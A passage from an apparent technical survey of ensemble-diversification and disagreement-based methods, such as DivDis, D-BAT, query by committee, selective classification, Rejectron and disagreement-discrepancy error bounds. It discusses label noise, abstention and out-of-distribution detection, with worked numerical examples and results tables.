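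Querying labels only where the heads disagree makes Δ larger. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each disputed input. Suppose the heads disagree on a quarter of the target data, and the better head is right on 90% of those inputs. The other head is right on the remaining 10%, so Δ is 0.8 on the disputed inputs. The heads do equally well on the rest of the data, so Δ is only 0.2 overall. The formula therefore gives 220 labels when querying from the whole target dataset, but 14 when querying only from the disputed inputs.

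That comparison overstates the saving in labels. Undisputed inputs change both heads' scores equally, so only the disputed inputs in a random sample affect the choice. About 56 random labels would include 14 on disputed inputs, so the real saving is roughly fourfold. The formula also gives a conservative estimate of the labels needed. In this example, a majority vote over labels on three randomly chosen disputed inputs would select the better head 97% of the time.

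The bound doesn't apply to DivDis's active querying, which selects the inputs with the largest disagreement rather than a random sample of disputed ones. Those extreme inputs may favour the better head. On the digit-and-vehicle images, that head recognised only about three quarters of the photographs, so one random disputed label would probably have picked the wrong head about a quarter of the time. The single active query did better, perhaps because the heads made fewer mistakes where both were confident. But extreme inputs can also be odd ones, such as badly lit photographs, on which the better head does worse. Sampling at random among the disputed inputs avoids this problem but needs a few more labels.

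### Query by committee

The idea of labelling items on which hypotheses disagree is much older than DivDis and comes from active learning, in which the learning program influences which items people label. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) randomly draw a committee of an even number of hypotheses from the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit the labels so far. They then look for an input that half the committee labels 0 and half labels 1. A teacher labels that input, and the process repeats with a new committee drawn from the hypotheses that remain. If the committee is large, each label removes about half of the version space, which is the most that any yes-or-no answer can be expected to remove.

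Their simplest example is a game of finding an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. Ten questions that each halve the remaining interval shrink it to 1/1024 of its length, while the error after n randomly chosen examples falls only in proportion to 1/n. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) proved that a committee of two gives a similar exponential improvement for linear classifiers if the inputs and the possible rules are spread fairly evenly.

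They also show that informative queries can leave the error high. If there are two kinds of input, each with its own unknown threshold, a learner could halve the version space with every query about one kind and never learn anything about the other. Their algorithm avoids this by drawing unlabelled inputs at random and requesting a label only when the two hypotheses differ. DivDis lacks this safeguard when it requests labels for only the most disputed inputs.

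Well before DivDis, researchers were choosing committees whose members differed. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) query inputs on which two extreme hypotheses differ. Both hypotheses fit the labels, but one gives label 1 to as many inputs as possible and the other to as few as possible. They also tried querying where a single network was uncertain, which failed in an example where label 1 belonged to two separate regions. The first random sample missed one region, and ten further rounds of queries missed it too because the network was confidently wrong there. In *Diverse Ensembles for Active Learning*, Melville and Mooney (2004) argue that committee members should fit the data but differ greatly from each other, and they use artificial training data to build such committees.

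Training the committee to disagree changes what a split vote means. When the members are random draws from the version space, an even split suggests that the label will eliminate about half of the remaining hypotheses. Two heads trained to disagree might instead represent 99% and 1% of the version space. Their disagreement shows that both answers are possible, but the label may eliminate little beyond one of the heads. However, nobody knows how to draw large networks evenly from the version space, and a committee trained to disagree can reveal disputes that a deep ensemble misses because its members share a simplicity bias.

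DivDis also stops once it has picked a head, whereas query by committee keeps using new labels to eliminate hypotheses. Continued querying still needs a suitable class of hypotheses. On 20 real datasets, the committees of near-optimal decision trees in *REALITrees* typically reached most of the possible gain in accuracy with fewer than half the labels that random sampling needed. But they did worse than random sampling when the labels came from a linear rule that small trees represent badly.

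### Choosing from a larger set

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn et al., 2025) presents CODA, a method for choosing among many existing models. CODA first treats the models' consensus as provisional labels and uses them to estimate how often each model confuses each pair of classes. It then selects the item whose true label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. In more than half of 26 tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best. Starting from the consensus could be a disadvantage under a complete spurious correlation, because most of the models may share the same wrong rule. The first few labels would then have to overcome an initial preference for that rule.

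Another option is to weight the hypotheses instead of choosing one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) gives each head a weight proportional to exp(−k), where k is the number of target labels it gets wrong, so each extra mistake multiplies the weight by about 0.37. The paper tests this method, HyRe, on reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. On a standard benchmark, a simple average of 100 heads was right 87.1% of the time. HyRe reached 86.5% with one label for each type of data, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten.

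HyRe's heads get their variety from random components, and no term in the loss rewards disagreement. On four other datasets with distribution shifts, reweighting the heads was no better than simply averaging them. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that the heads did not cover the behaviour those datasets required.

### When the labeller makes the same mistake

All of these results depend on correct labels for the queried items. The original theory of query by committee assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes, and Freund and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem. In the DivDis experiments, the correct labels already existed. In the easy-to-hard setting, the queried items are hard ones that people may not be able to label reliably.

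Suppose that of 100 answers to hard questions, 45 are correct and look correct, 45 are wrong and look wrong, 5 are wrong but look correct, and 5 are correct but look wrong. One head has learned to predict whether an answer is correct, and the other whether it looks correct. The labeller cannot check the answers and judges them by how they look.

| Answers labelled | Labels that match "is correct" | Labels that match "looks correct" |
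|---|---|---|
| The 10 disputed answers | 0 | 10 |
| All 100 answers | 90 | 100 |

The labeller is right about 90% of the answers but wrong about every disputed one, so querying disagreements selects the wrong head. Random querying is no safer, because the undisputed answers don't affect the choice. More labels only increase confidence in the wrong head. On the disputed answers Δ is 1, and the formula gives nine labels, after which a user would have 95% confidence in "looks correct".

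The relevant error rate is how often the labeller is wrong on disputed items. The table gives the probability that a majority of the labels selects the intended head, assuming one head is right on every disputed item and the labeller's mistakes are independent.

| Labeller's error rate on disputed items | 1 label | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 95% |
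| 60% | 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Extra labels help if their error rate is below 50% and do harm if it is above. Occasional mistakes are therefore manageable, as long as no single label counts for too much. Lee, Williams and colleagues found that HyRe did worse when it weighted heads by cross-entropy instead of counting mistakes. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one mislabelled example can reduce a good head's weight almost to zero. With ten labels on one dataset, accuracy was 62.3% with cross-entropy and 71.3% with a simple count.

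Label errors are more serious when they consistently support one wrong rule, as they do when a labeller goes by appearances. In *REALITrees*, the tree committees kept their advantage when 25% of the labels were flipped at random and lost it at 45%, but random noise doesn't test for such errors because it favours no particular wrong rule.

### What can replace unreliable labels?

One option is to pay for a few labels from someone who can judge the hard items. In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) study a learner that can query a cheap labeller, such as a medical resident, or an expensive expert, such as a physician. They train a classifier to predict where the two will differ and consult the expert only there. Whenever this classifier misses a difference, a wrong label enters the training data, and the final model can stay biased however much data it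 gets. They therefore strictly limit how often the classifier may miss a difference, and reduce calls to the expert only within that limit.

Their method assumes that a classifier with few such misses exists, and needs expert labels to train it. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) criticises the earlier approach for relying on a strong assumption of this kind and offers an algorithm that doesn't need to know the cheap labeller's accuracy in advance. Neither method can save many expert labels in the example with 100 answers, because the cheap labeller is wrong exactly where the heads disagree, so the expert would have to label every queried item. That may still be affordable, since five labels from an expert with a 10% error rate would select the intended head 99% of the time.

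Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later. With the competing epidemic forecasts described earlier, we can wait for the peak and see which one was closer. This avoids relying on anyone's judgement, but it can be slow, and the answers to many hard questions never become known. The outcomes that do become known can also be a biased sample. If doctors follow up only the patients the current model flags, they may never learn about the disputed cases it missed.

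Inspecting which parts of the input each head uses is attractive because a person can do it on easy items. It works best when the competing features are in separate places, like a digit and a photograph. But "is correct" and "looks correct" may depend on the same sentences, so a map of the important words might look the same for both heads. A user who knows which way the labeller tends to err might use that instead, for example by favouring the stricter head if the labeller accepts too many answers.

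A user can also accept answers only where the hypotheses agree, without choosing a hypothesis. These answers are correct if one of the hypotheses is the intended rule. In the example, this gives 90 correct answers and leaves ten questions unanswered. If training has created unnecessary disagreement, the user also loses answers that the easy labels had already determined.

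## When does agreement among the hypotheses prove an answer right?

If the intended rule is one of the hypotheses, any answer they all agree on is correct, because it is also the intended rule's answer. This holds for any training method and any number of hypotheses, however different the hard items are from the easy ones. A majority isn't enough, because the intended rule may be in the minority.

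Trained models are rarely exactly right, so a guarantee that allows for errors is more useful. Suppose one member errs on a share ε of the target inputs, and all the members agree on a share u. The user needs to know that such a member exists, but not which one it is. A unanimous answer can be wrong only where that member is wrong, so wrong unanimous answers make up at most ε of all target inputs and at most ε/u of the unanimous ones. If the member errs on 2% of inputs and the set is unanimous on 80%, at most 2.5% of the unanimous answers are wrong. If the set is unanimous on only 10%, the limit rises to 20%, because all the member's mistakes could fall in that small part.

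Adding hypotheses never breaks this guarantee, but it can reduce the number of unanimous answers. For example, a set that contains a rule and its exact opposite is never unanimous. It is hard to be sure of coverage, which trained sets often lack, without abstaining on almost everything.

### Keeping every rule that fits

One way to ensure coverage is to keep the whole version space. Cohn and colleagues define the "region of uncertainty" as the inputs on which at least two rules in the version space disagree. If the intended rule is in the version space, any rule that fits the labels can be wrong only inside this region, so its error rate is at most the share of inputs that fall there.

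Suppose the model can use only straight lines through the centre of the square, and there are enough source points to determine the labels throughout both source quadrants. The region then consists of the two disputed quadrants, which hold half the target data. If "left or right" is the intended rule, "up or down" has an error of 50%, which is the limit, and the diagonal has an error of 25%.

For most classes of rules, nobody can compute exactly which region of inputs the labels leave unsettled. Cohn and colleagues compare approximations that are too large, which waste some queries, with approximations that are too small, which miss some unsettled inputs. A handful of trained hypotheses gives a region that is too small. Any input on which they differ certainly belongs to the region, but they may all agree on an input where some rule that nobody trained would differ.

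### Abstaining without unanimity

A selective classifier consists of a rule and a test that decides which inputs get an answer. Its answer rate is the share of inputs that pass the test. Papers on selective classification call this rate "coverage", but it is different from coverage of the intended rule. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the strategy of answering only when all hypotheses in the version space agree. This strategy never makes a mistake if the labels are free of noise and the intended rule is in the class.

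They also prove that no other strategy guaranteed to make no errors can answer more inputs. If a strategy answers an input on which two rules that fit the data differ, its answer could be wrong, because either rule could be the intended one. Setting a threshold on a single model's confidence, the usual way to decide when to abstain, is not the optimal test.

The price depends on the number of rules. For a finite class F and m labelled examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strategy abstains on at most a share

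(|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of new inputs from the same distribution. The corresponding limit on the error of an ordinary classifier, which answers everything, contains ln |F| instead of |F| ln 2. The table compares the two for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Rules in the class | Limit on abstentions, zero error | Limit on error, no abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.72% | 0.08% |
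| 1,000 | 7.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 0.12% |

The abstention limit is close to the best possible. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, each rule labels one input 1 and all others 0. If the examples seen all have label 0, any unseen input could still be the one with label 1, so the strategy has to abstain on all of them.

With infinitely many rules, the strategy may never answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight boundary passing between them. However many points the learner has seen, a new point on an arc sticks out beyond the line joining its neighbours, so some straight boundary fits all the known labels but cuts the new point off from the rest of its class. The strategy therefore abstains on every new input, even though the only rules it considers are straight lines. If the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped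 (Gaussian) clusters, however, linear classifiers have a guaranteed answer rate that rises with the amount of data.

These answer rates all depend on new inputs resembling the labelled ones. The guarantee of zero error applies to each input separately, so it still holds under a distribution shift, but the answer rate can fall. In the square, a learner restricted to lines through the centre could answer nearly all new source points but only half the target points.

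### Why a rich class abstains on almost everything new

For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a way to check whether the version space is unanimous without listing every classifier in it. The learner adds the new input to the labelled data with label 0 and checks whether any linear classifier fits, then does the same with label 1. If both fits succeed, two classifiers in the version space disagree on that input, so the learner abstains.

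If a large neural network replaced the line, both fits would succeed for almost any new input, since such networks can memorise arbitrary labels. The same happens in the square once the boundary can curve freely, because a narrow loop can go around any unseen point and reverse its label, even deep inside a source quadrant. The version space then contains the intended rule, but its members agree only on inputs already seen. A near-optimal set makes this worse, because when the tolerance ε is above zero, a flexible class contains rules that relabel any patch of inputs holding no more than a share ε of the source data.

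A useful guarantee therefore needs a restricted class of hypotheses, and each restriction risks excluding the intended rule. Diversification keeps only two or a few hypotheses, so they often all agree, but their agreement doesn't prove the answer right because the intended rule may not be among them.

*Agnostic Selective Classification*, a later paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, deals with classes that contain no perfect rule. A learner that may abstain on some inputs can match the best rule in the class on the rest. How often it abstains depends on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how fast the region of disagreement grows as the learner admits rules slightly worse than the best. Because the guarantee is only to match the best rule, a unanimous answer can be wrong on a hard item if that rule is wrong there.

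### Asking for a label after every abstention

Li, Littman and Walsh's KWIK framework, named after their 2008 paper *Knows What It Knows*, drops the assumption that new inputs resemble old ones. An adversary may choose the inputs, one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or replies "I don't know" and then receives the correct label. With high probability, all its answers must be accurate, and it may reply "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

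If the class is finite and the labels are free of noise, the learner can keep every rule that fits the labels so far (the version space) and answer only when all of those rules agree. Each time it replies "I don't know", it receives a label that eliminates at least one rule, so with |H| rules in the class it can give that reply at most |H| − 1 times. For example, suppose one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever present, unless a particular other patron is there to keep the peace. Ten patrons form 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner replies "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons could need 1,024 labels.

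Labels can also determine the answer for a case unlike any in the data. Suppose the cost of crossing a link in a network is a weighted sum of three known numbers, but the weights are unknown. A traveller has crossed links described by (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), at costs of 3 and 1. A link described by (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2, because (0, 1, 1) is the difference between the first two. All the weights that fit the data give this cost, but they give different costs for (0, 0, 1), so the traveller has to try that link to learn its cost. If the true rule is linear, labels for d well-chosen cases determine the answer for every case described by d numbers.

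Never guessing can require very many labels for other classes. Suppose the intended rule gives label 1 only if certain yes-or-no features out of n are all present. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that may not guess can need a number of labels that grows like 2^(n/2). For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with on the order of a million labels.

The framework also relies on correct labels for the items that the learner cannot answer. *Reliable prediction* proposes using KWIK learning to predict a person's answers to questions, requesting training data wherever the prediction would be unreliable. This suits a system meant to predict what the person would say. But on hard questions, a person who judges by appearances would teach the learner to predict what looks correct, and the learner would eventually stop requesting labels.

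### Unfamiliar inputs without extra labels

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, come closest to the setting of diversification. Their learner gets labelled inputs from one distribution and unlabelled inputs from another, which may be completely different. It may abstain, and it never receives target labels. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled data.
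2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on the labelled inputs and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining target inputs as possible.
3. Abstain wherever c and h differ, and repeat the search on what is left.
4. Stop when no rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the target inputs.

The stopping test proves that h answers at most a share ε of the target inputs wrongly. The intended rule is in the class and fits the labels, so it is one of the candidates for c. If h still gave wrong answers on more than a share ε of the target inputs, the search could have chosen the intended rule and continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

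Suppose h is the diagonal in the square example, where the hypotheses are lines through the centre. The first search finds a line close to "left or right" or "up or down", which differs from the diagonal on about a quarter of the target data. The second search finds the other, and the learner then abstains on nearly all the disputed points. D-BAT resembles the first round of this procedure, but D-BAT with two models stops there. The two models would agree on a quarter of the target points even though those points were still in dispute.

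The guarantee covers errors on the target data and abstentions on the source data. For a class with VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n,

where n is both the number of labelled inputs and the number of unlabelled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron answers wrongly on at most 2ε* of target inputs and abstains on at most ε* of source inputs. Straight lines in a plane have d = 3, so with 100,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the limits are 10.9% and 5.5%. They shrink roughly with the square root of n, whereas the error in ordinary learning shrinks roughly in proportion to n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes make this slower rate unavoidable. The error limit counts wrong answers as a share of all target inputs, so a user must divide it by the answer rate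 to get the error among answers, as with ε/u.

The abstention rate on the target data can exceed the rate on the source data by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. This distance is 0.5 in the square. It is 1 if every hard item is recognisably different from every easy one, and the learner may then abstain on every hard item. If the data are noisy, so that even the best rule in the class errs on a share η of both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √η. A noise rate of 1% can therefore lead to errors and abstentions of about 10%.

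A variant of Rejectron searches, without using the labels, for any two rules that agree on the source inputs and differ on the target inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues tested it on handwritten letters, with only lower-case letters in the source data and capitals mixed into the target data, and it abstained mostly on the capitals. It can abstain unnecessarily because it may consider rules that the labels would rule out.

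### Disagreement as a limit on one model's error

Pagliardini and colleagues derive D-BAT from a limit on the error of its first model. Let dis(f, g) be the share of target inputs on which f and g differ, and let h* be the rule, which they assume to exist, that is right on both the source and the target data. Then

error of h₁ = dis(h₁, h*) ≤ max dis(h₁, h),

where the maximum is over all rules h that fit the source labels. The inequality holds because h* is one of those rules. A rule that fits the labels but differs from h₁ as much as possible therefore gives a worst case for h₁, and D-BAT trains its second model to be such a rule.

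This limit can be lower than the size of the region of uncertainty, because it measures disagreement with one rival rule at a time. In the square with straight lines, the region holds half the target data, but no permitted line differs from the diagonal on more than a quarter of the data. The diagonal's true error is also a quarter. However, the limit applies to the average over the target data, so it does not identify the items on which the model is wrong.

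The last step of the derivation replaces the maximum disagreement with that of the second model that training finds, and Pagliardini and colleagues write this step with an "approximately equal" sign. The trained model's disagreement cannot exceed the maximum, so it may be less than the true error. Suppose the first model, h₁, is "up or down", the intended rule is "left or right", and training returns the diagonal as the second model. The two models differ on 25% of the target data, but h₁ is wrong on 50%.

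Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn this into a limit that users can calculate. The disagreement discrepancy between two rules is their disagreement on the target data minus their disagreement on the source data. For any model h, the target error equals the source error plus the discrepancy between h and the intended rule. Since nobody knows the intended rule on the target data, Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic g, a second model whose discrepancy with h is as large as possible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

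target error ≤ source error + discrepancy(h, g) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs used to measure these quantities. Suppose there are 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01. If h has a source error of 3%, and the critic differs from it on 20% of target inputs and 1% of source inputs, the limit is 3 + 19 + 3.4 = 25.4%.

The theorem assumes that the critic's discrepancy with h is at least as large as the intended rule's. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. They defend it on the grounds that the critic was chosen to have a large discrepancy with h, whereas the intended rule was not. The critic can therefore be a linear model on features the network has already learned, even if the intended rule is not linear. They also argue that if every reasonably simple rule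 that fits the source labels implies a low error for h, a low error is more likely than a very complicated intended rule.

The tests covered 11 image datasets. The table gives the share of cases in which the true error was at or below the predicted value, and the average gap between the two in percentage points. Domain-adversarial training makes a network's features look alike on source and target data. The last row is an earlier method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence and isn't intended as a limit on the error.

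| Prediction | Held, other training | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic uses only the model's output scores | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| The same, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| Confidence-based estimate | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |

A less flexible critic gave a tighter limit that failed more often. Domain-adversarial training increased the failures because it removes the differences between the two datasets that a critic needs in order to agree with h on one and disagree on the other. The remedy Daniels and colleagues suggest for disagreement on the wrong grounds would likewise make low disagreement weaker evidence that the model is right.

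### The disagreement that training misses

Finding the best critic is intractable, so the calculated limit depends on how well training searches for it. Marchant and colleagues warn that a poor search makes the limit look better, because the critic finds less disagreement and the predicted error falls. The limit may then drop below the true error. When they repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, their own loss gave more reliable limits than the earlier one, but for small values of δ the limits from both losses failed more often than the theorem allows. Some of the models had domain-adversarial training, which may partly explain the extra failures.

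They also altered target images to widen the gap between the limit and the true error. Of the three losses they compared, theirs found the most disagreement in every case when half the images were altered, and in 87.5% of cases when none were. Even the best of the three may fall far short of the true maximum disagreement, which nobody could calculate.

Marchant and colleagues' proof for the new loss assumes unlimited data and critics of unlimited flexibility. Such critics, like the D-BAT model in the camera example, could reverse the model's answers on every recognisable target input. Marchant and colleagues note that no comparable proof exists for the deep networks people use in practice, and they leave the error from limited data to future work.

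Rosenfeld and Garg found a partial warning sign that a critic is too limited to find disagreement. When they gave the critic too few features, it took much longer to learn to agree with the model on the source data. They turned this delay into a score that roughly tracked how tight the limit was. Finding little disagreement is better evidence for the model's answers if the critic was flexible enough to find more.

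### Agents that ask for help or refuse to act

An agent can treat disagreement as a reason to stop. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The agent gives each possible model of the demonstrator a prior weight and updates the weights as it observes the demonstrator's choices. At each step it keeps the models with the most weight, down to a chosen threshold. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

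Suppose two models remain. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The agent chooses A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If each model gave probability 1 to a different action, the agent would always ask. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent asks less and less often over time. They also prove a limit on how likely the agent can make an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

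They illustrate this with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a choice.

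The guarantee requires a threshold well below the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting it a few orders of magnitude lower, and acknowledge that the designers will have to estimate that weight because they don't know the true model. In the restaurant example, the threshold was 10⁻¹⁴.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same idea to refusing dangerous actions. A Bayesian learner assigns weights to theories of the world, and each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the learner discards only theories whose weights fall below that level, it keeps the true theory. The highest harm probability among the remaining theories is then an upper limit on the true probability, and the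 agent can refuse to act when that limit is too high.

If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the threshold must be below 0.00005. The agent then has to take into account some theories that it considers extremely unlikely, and one alarming theory among them is enough to block an action. The agent therefore abstains more often, as it would with a rich class of rules.

The prior weight matters especially when the spurious correlation is complete. Cohen and colleagues mention a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. If "is correct" takes 20 more bits to describe than "looks correct to the labeller", it starts with about a millionth of the other rule's weight, and the easy labels never change that ratio. A threshold of one in a hundred thousand would remove "is correct" from the set, and the remaining rules could then agree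 on a wrong answer without triggering a request for help. Networks trained by DivDis or D-BAT don't have explicit prior weights, so a user can't check whether the threshold is low enough.

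## Does disagreement in trained networks mark the undecided cases?

Training with DivDis or D-BAT does not guarantee that the networks' disagreement marks the undecided cases, so we can judge that disagreement as a detector and count its mistakes. The detector flags every item on which the hypotheses give different answers. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are undecided, and its recall is the share of undecided items that are flagged.

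A useful way to count undecided cases is to name the competing rules in advance, such as "is correct" and "looks correct to the labeller", and count only the items on which they conflict. Otherwise nearly every new item would count as undecided, because a flexible network could give it either label. Unfamiliar items are not necessarily undecided. A blurred image of a zero above a car looks unlike the training images, but the digit rule and the vehicle rule still give it the same label, so flagging it is a false alarm. Flagging an item that is only noisy or beyond the model's ability is also a false alarm.

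### Base rates

Suppose 100 of 1,000 target items are undecided. A method that forces disagreement on half of the items flags 500, of which at most 100 can be undecided, so its precision is at most 20%. Forcing disagreement on every item would give a precision of 10%. Now suppose 500 items are undecided and a method encourages disagreement on only 100. Its flags may all be correct, but it may miss 400 undecided items, which would make its recall 20%. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 could have recall this low, although its heads can disagree on more items than the bound requires.

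Most of the experiments on image detection report AUROC, which, unlike precision, doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are. The table shows a detector that flags 80% of undecided items and 10% of all others.

| Undecided items in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

A user who doesn't know the mix rate therefore can't tell from a good AUROC whether most flags will be worth checking.

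### D-BAT on inputs without a right answer

Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT ensembles are uncertain about inputs unlike their training data. They trained pairs of small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and to disagree with each other on unlabelled digits from 2 to 9. They blended a zero and a one by adding t times the one to (1 − t) times the zero, for values of t from −1 to 2. The result is the original zero when t is 0, the original one when t is 1, and a mixture in between. Outside that range, the formula exaggerates one digit and subtracts the other.

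The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the pair's average prediction, which is highest when the prediction is split evenly between the labels, as happens when two models confidently contradict each other. Over 20 runs, ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, while D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about images far from it. Both kinds of pair were about 99% accurate on normal digits.

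Pagliardini and colleagues count high uncertainty as correct for every blended image. That standard is too generous for finding undecided cases. An exaggerated 1 with a faint 0 subtracted from it is arguably still a 1 under any sensible rule, in which case uncertainty about it is a false alarm.

Their other test used the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained ensembles of four networks to classify five of its ten categories and to disagree on photographs from the other five, then tested them on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different categories. For comparison, they also trained deep ensembles and networks with MC-Dropout, a method that runs one network many times with some of its units switched off at random.

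| Method | Accuracy on the trained categories (%) | Probability given to the chosen label on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 92.0 | Often above 0.9 |
| MC-Dropout | 90.4 | Often above 0.9 |
| D-BAT | 91.2 | Mostly below 0.7 |

D-BAT was far less overconfident, with almost no loss of accuracy. But an average confidence below 0.7 doesn't show how the four networks' predictions were split. If all four were fully confident and split three to one, the average for the winning label would be 0.75. An average below 0.7 could come from a more even split, or from each network having low confidence.

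These photographs also have no correct answer among the five trained categories. D-BAT had trained its networks to disagree on small photographs from five other categories, and that disagreement carried over to CIFAR-100. D-BAT therefore detects unfamiliar objects well, but this is a different task from detecting when two rules conflict on a familiar object.

The digit-and-vehicle images described earlier are closer to what is needed, because an image that pairs a zero with a truck is undecided by construction. D-BAT's second model recognised the vehicle in 73.3% of test images, half of which broke the usual pairing. Assuming the first model always answers from the digit, this accuracy doesn't determine how well disagreement detects undecided images. If all the second model's mistakes were on images that break the pairing, the models would disagree on 47% of the undecided images and on no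 others. If all its mistakes were on images that keep the pairing, the models would disagree on every undecided image but also on 53% of the rest, giving a precision of 65%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since images that keep the pairing resemble the training data. D-BAT may therefore have missed around half of the undecided images, even though its second model clearly learned something about the vehicle.

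### Disagreement on hard training images

D-BAT needs a separate set of unlabelled inputs, and it is not obvious what that set should be for ImageNet, with its 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues avoid needing one in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, where OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data. Their method, SED, applies the D-BAT penalty to the labelled training images and gives the hardest ones the most weight.

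Let ℓ_n be the ensemble's cross-entropy loss on training image n, calculated from the average of the members' raw scores, and let ℓ̄ be the average of these losses over the batch. The image's weight is

w_n = ℓ_n / ℓ̄².

If a batch of four images has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the average is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 6.4. Early in training, the losses might all be ten times as large, which would make the weights a tenth as large. The ensemble members are therefore under little pressure to disagree until they have learned enough for their errors to identify hard images. Training treats the weights as constants, so the members cannot lower the penalty by changing the weights directly.

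The full objective is the ordinary loss plus λ times the weighted penalty. Five members form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225, so comparing every pair would be slow. SED instead picks one pair at random for each batch. With five members, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53. To save more time, Rubinstein and colleagues start from a large pretrained network and train only its last two layers.

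This brings back D-BAT's conflict between labels and penalty, because every image the penalty applies to now has a label. Take an ensemble of two with λ = 1, and suppose one member is already certain of the correct label for an image whose weight is 6.4. With the weight held fixed, the other member does best by giving that label a probability of only 1 / (1 + 6.4), or 0.14, because the penalty outweighs the label. A high loss also doesn't mean that the source labels leave the image's class undecided, since the image may be mislabelled or just difficult.

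### Counting the different answers

SED has its own measure of disagreement, the predictive diversity score, which is the sum over all labels of the highest probability that any member gives each label. The published formula also divides by the number of labels. The figures here omit that division, which doesn't affect the ranking of images. If every member is fully confident, the score is the number of different answers they give. For two members, it is one plus the total variation distance between their predictions.

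Unlike the usual score, which is the highest of the members' averaged probabilities, the diversity score can in principle distinguish shared doubt from disagreement between members. Suppose two members both give labels A and B a probability of 0.5 each, as they might for a noisy item. The highest average is 0.5 and the diversity score is 1. If instead one member is certain of A and the other of B, the highest average is still 0.5, but the diversity score is 2.

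Rubinstein and colleagues used both scores to distinguish ordinary ImageNet validation images from images in four other sets. Two sets contained corrupted images from ImageNet categories, and the other two, from iNaturalist and OpenImages, showed categories that ImageNet lacks. Each ensemble had five members. The versions of DivDis and D-BAT in this comparison trained on the same frozen features as SED and used another set of unusual images for disagreement. The table gives AUROC.

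| Method | Score | Mild corruption | Strong corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Highest probability | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Deep ensemble | Highest average | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble with varied training settings | Highest average | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Deep ensemble | Diversity | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
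| DivDis | Diversity | 0.600 | 0.851 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| D-BAT | Diversity | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
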